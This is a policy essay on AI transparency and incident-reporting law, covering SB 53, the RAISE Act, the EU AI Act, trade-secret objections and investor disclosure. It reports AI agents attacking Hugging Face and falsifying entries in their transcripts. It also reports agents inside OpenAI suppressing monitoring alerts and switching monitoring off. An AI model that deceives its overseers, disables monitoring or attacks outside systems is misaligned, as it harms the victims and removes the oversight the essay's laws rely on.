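A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company chooses what to promise on each subject, but it can be fined for breaking those promises.

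This gives legal force to commitments that used to be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones, because a precise promise is easier to break. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that most frameworks were already too vague for outsiders to enforce. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

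The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the day it makes a new frontier model available. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

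The law has no exception for products called previews. If Google released a model above the compute threshold today and published its safety results 22 days later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would probably be breaking the law. But a summary of results can still leave out the number of tasks, the margin of error and most of the other details readers need to check a safety claim.

A company must issue a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users might not have required a new report, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle.

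A developer that redacts these documents generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could therefore later check whether information withheld as a trade secret was actually an embarrassing test result.

#### The private reports

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another "reasonable schedule" in writing.

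Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
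- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the Act is unlikely to reveal much about how the military uses a model.

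These thresholds are so high that the law didn't cover the incidents that made it seem most necessary. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, and that its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Nobody died in the attack, and there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. The attack comes closest to fitting the fourth category, because METR found that some of the agents had falsified entries in their transcripts. But OpenAI could argue that the falsifications were minor and didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

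#### The fine

Only California's attorney general can sue for the Act's penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year earns that in about 13 minutes. Ten violations could cost it $10 million, or a little over two hours' revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same company $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

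The size of the fine matters less for private reports than for public ones. Suppose a company expects to lose $20 million in contracts if customers hear about an incident. A $1 million fine would be unlikely to persuade it to tell the public, but might persuade it to tell the Office of Emergency Services, because a confidential report shouldn't drive customers away. Confidentiality therefore makes a small fine more effective, but it also keeps the public from learning about the incident.

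### Duties that begin too late

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so neither requires a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, SB 53 did not require it to publish the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse than its predecessor.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four laws and proposals from 2025 deal with developers' internal use of their models. It traces the gaps to ordinary product regulation, which takes effect when a product goes on sale. An internal model may never be sold. Its developer can try it on a few experiments, then give it access to more code, and later depend on it for most research, without a single moment that clearly counts as deployment.

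| Law or bill | What it requires for a model used only internally | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public policy on internal use; private risk summaries; reports of critical incidents | Officials don't automatically get the evidence behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration of the company | Registration doesn't show which internal models the company has |
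| EU AI Act and Code | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, for companies that signed the Code | The detailed model report is due only when the model goes on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Code, training data and weights, if the government asks for them | Officials have to know whom to ask, and the ban on deployment doesn't cover internal use |

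The two state laws address internal use most directly. They require a company's framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". But they don't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees, the length of time or the importance of the work. A company could let ten researchers use a model to write most of the training code for its successor and argue that use by ten people isn't extensive.

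European law is harder to interpret on internal use. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but it defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a model may be exempt from the Act's duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably qualify, but one that helps to build the next commercial model might not, because that work clearly matters to the company's products.

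The Code of Practice is meant to close the gap by covering a model's whole lifecycle. Signatories must reassess a model when its computing power or access to tools changes enough, and must update their reports when they have reason to think their earlier safety case no longer holds. But signatories make these judgements themselves. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model assessed in January and then fine-tuned, connected to new tools and given new work throughout February. Each change may look minor, but by March the model can do much more than it could when the company assessed it.

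Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. A regulator can demand details once it knows a law covers a model, but it needs some of those details to find out whether the law applies. Users, journalists and competitors alert regulators to problems with a public product, but nobody outside the company can do that for an internal one.

This problem seems less serious for identifying companies than for identifying models. California has no register of developers, but its officials don't need one to know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. They may well not know how many unreleased models each company has or what its staff use them for, and New York's register won't include that information. A short notice whenever a company starts using a new frontier model for its own research would help more, and the notice could stay confidential.

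Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal version of this idea in October. The proposal would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### The trade-secret objection

Developers' most common legal objection to disclosure is that it would destroy their trade secrets. xAI has made this argument in court against AB 2013, another California law. According to CalMatters, the law's main rule requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post documentation about their training data online. The rule has applied since January 2026 and covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022.

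AB 2013 requires a general description of the training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, whether the company bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them. Unlike SB 53, the law doesn't let a company withhold trade secrets.

xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. A trade secret has value only while competitors don't know it, so forced publication could in principle destroy it completely. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a government can owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets, particularly after promising to keep them confidential. It was less sympathetic where a company had handed over its data knowing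 that the government might disclose them.

In March 2026, a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would force it to reveal any. This was a reasonable response to a claim that everything about a model's training data is secret, especially since five of the companies in the transparency index had published the size of theirs. A company with better evidence about a particular dataset could still succeed.

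The objection is stronger for some items than for others. Competitors might benefit a lot from learning that a company had licensed an unusual archive of scientific data or found a better way to remove bad examples. They would gain very little from knowing whether the data included personal information. A law could solve most of this problem by allowing redactions as SB 53 does, with the company explaining what it removed and keeping the original.

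### Enforcement so far

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards to prevent such a model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

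The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise a company writes for itself. OpenAI may always have intended the reading it gave, but outsiders had only the published text. The Midas Project couldn't ask a court to decide, because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under that part of the Act.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pursued OpenAI more forcefully over its agents' attacks. At the beginning of October, his office announced a subpoena as part of a formal investigation (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, and his office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

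California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. Attorney General Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

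Bonta also argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. OpenAI has published more about the Hugging Face attack than most companies would, but it left Representative Casar's questions about the number of incidents unanswered. A court can order a company to hand over records, so the suit may produce evidence that Congress failed to get.

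In the complaint, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That sounds close to the fourth kind of critical safety incident under SB 53. If the agents did this deceptively and outside a test, and it showed a higher risk of catastrophe, OpenAI had 15 days to report it to the state. The public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

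The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It can also demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that ignores a formal information request, or gives a misleading answer, risks the same 3% fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules. The Commission can therefore put pressure on a company before proving any other violation. But a company's answers go to the Commission, and the public may see them only if the Commission later publishes a decision.

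A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Federal law doesn't require these companies to publish safety results, but it does forbid deceptive business practices. A company that advertises strict testing it hasn't done could therefore face greater legal risk than one that says nothing about its testing. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public may not learn much until the agency brings a case.

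### Federal promises

The top AI companies prefer a lighter approach. Their executives endorsed a federal plan that favours self-regulation at a meeting in Washington at the end of September, which a review by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq contrasts with California's new laws. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the resulting White House accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

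The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. It could still help, because a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it will face questions from investors and journalists. But an auditor who reports only to the company's board gives the public almost nothing to judge. The FTC might treat a broken promise as deception, though it would need evidence that the company had misled consumers.

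The administration has also been slow to disclose its own plans. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced a federal AI framework. Trump had ordered the framework in an executive order earlier in the year, but the administration had not yet released it. Officials often keep drafts private. If companies could read and influence this one while the public couldn't, however, they had a say in their own disclosure rules that nobody else had.

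### California's November proposals

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from four experts for a much stronger state law. They would have the state set basic safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

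Several of the proposals described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* concern disclosure. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count as critical. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Legal protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

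The wider definition of an incident is probably more useful than the shorter deadline. A 48-hour deadline would make no difference after an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the company still didn't have to report it. The figure for computing power would be a good measure of how quickly a company is automating its research. If it rose from 5% to 40% of the total in six months, officials would have a clear reason to ask more questions, and competitors would learn little about the company's methods.

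The experts also want the state to license auditors, with the power to revoke their licences, and to consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. METR has admitted that fear of losing access influenced how it drafted its Hugging Face report, which supports this claim. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about whether a company would invite it back.

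California passed two laws this year on independent checks of AI. According to WilmerHale, AB 1405 creates a public-sector registry of AI auditors, who from 2029 must meet rules on independence and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 directs the state to write rules for independent organisations that check AI systems against laws and standards. Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both.

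None of the November proposals is law yet. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, supports them and considers them much stronger than anything a government had proposed before. He argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California has time to act before Congress and that companies can't move all their researchers out of the state within months. He sees a court challenge as a bigger threat to the plan than Congress overriding it.

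The timetable is tight for an industry that releases new models every few weeks. Newsom raised the possibility of a special session, but Chris Micheli, a specialist in the legislature, told KALW he thought it unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). The new legislature was due to meet briefly on 7 December and then break until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

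### What Anthropic has to tell investors

Anthropic took on another set of disclosure duties when it listed its shares in November 2026. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must publish a prospectus with audited accounts and descriptions of its business, its important legal disputes and the main risks to investors. Afterwards, it must file quarterly and annual reports and announce certain important events within four business days.

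These filings can reveal facts that a system card leaves out, including how much the company spends on computing, how heavily it depends on one supplier or customer, and whether a government investigation threatens its revenue. Anthropic's managers also have to be careful with optimistic claims about safety, because investors can sue over a false or misleading statement that affected the share price, and they could seek far more in damages than California's maximum fine.

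Securities law exists to protect investors. A company generally has to disclose information only if a specific rule requires it or if silence would make something it has already said misleading. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that saying nothing at all isn't fraud under the main anti-fraud rule. Whether a company must disclose information often also depends on whether it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

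Suppose an AI agent from a company with $40 billion in annual revenue breaks into a hospital's computers. The company pays the hospital $2 million, and nobody else finds out. Because the payment is only 0.005% of a year's revenue, the company might decide that investors don't need to know, although patients would surely want to. But the incident could become material to investors if news of it threatened to lose the company a large contract or lead to a new law.

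The rule on cybersecurity incidents has a similar gap. A listed company must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule covers only attacks on the company's own systems. If a developer's AI agents attack someone else, the victim may have to report the attack under this rule even though the developer doesn't. The developer might still have to mention the incident elsewhere as a legal or business risk.

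A stock market listing therefore gives outsiders much better information about Anthropic's finances, and some information about its safety when safety affects those finances. A company whose shares don't trade publicly has no comparable duty to the general public, so Anthropic may now have to reveal costs and contracts that a private rival can keep secret.

### Whether reports to officials make companies accountable

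Private reporting can be useful even if the public never reads the reports. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before the state writes stricter rules. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them choose their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence to officials who can check it. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. (One of the authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the reports.)

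SB 53 is weakest on checking what companies report. Companies send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't clearly give the office power to demand the tests behind them. An official who reads that a company judges its internal risk to be low can't tell from the summary whether the company tested for two days or two months. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

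Reporting to the Office of Emergency Services meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. The office can review an incident report and pass it to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, and the attorney general can sue. But the office doesn't have to pass on any particular report, and voters have no obvious way to notice if it misses a warning or accepts a poor explanation.

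From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Suppose the first report counts eight incidents, five of them from internal use. Legislators would learn that internal use is a problem, but a hospital choosing between two developers wouldn't learn whether one of them was responsible for all eight.

For now, private reporting mostly gives officials information. Companies would be more accountable if the office also published which of them had filed their summaries on time, how many incidents each had reported, and how often officials had asked for more evidence. Because there are so few large developers, publishing these figures by company would put pressure on each one. The figures would not help an attacker break into a model, and they would probably give competitors nothing to copy.
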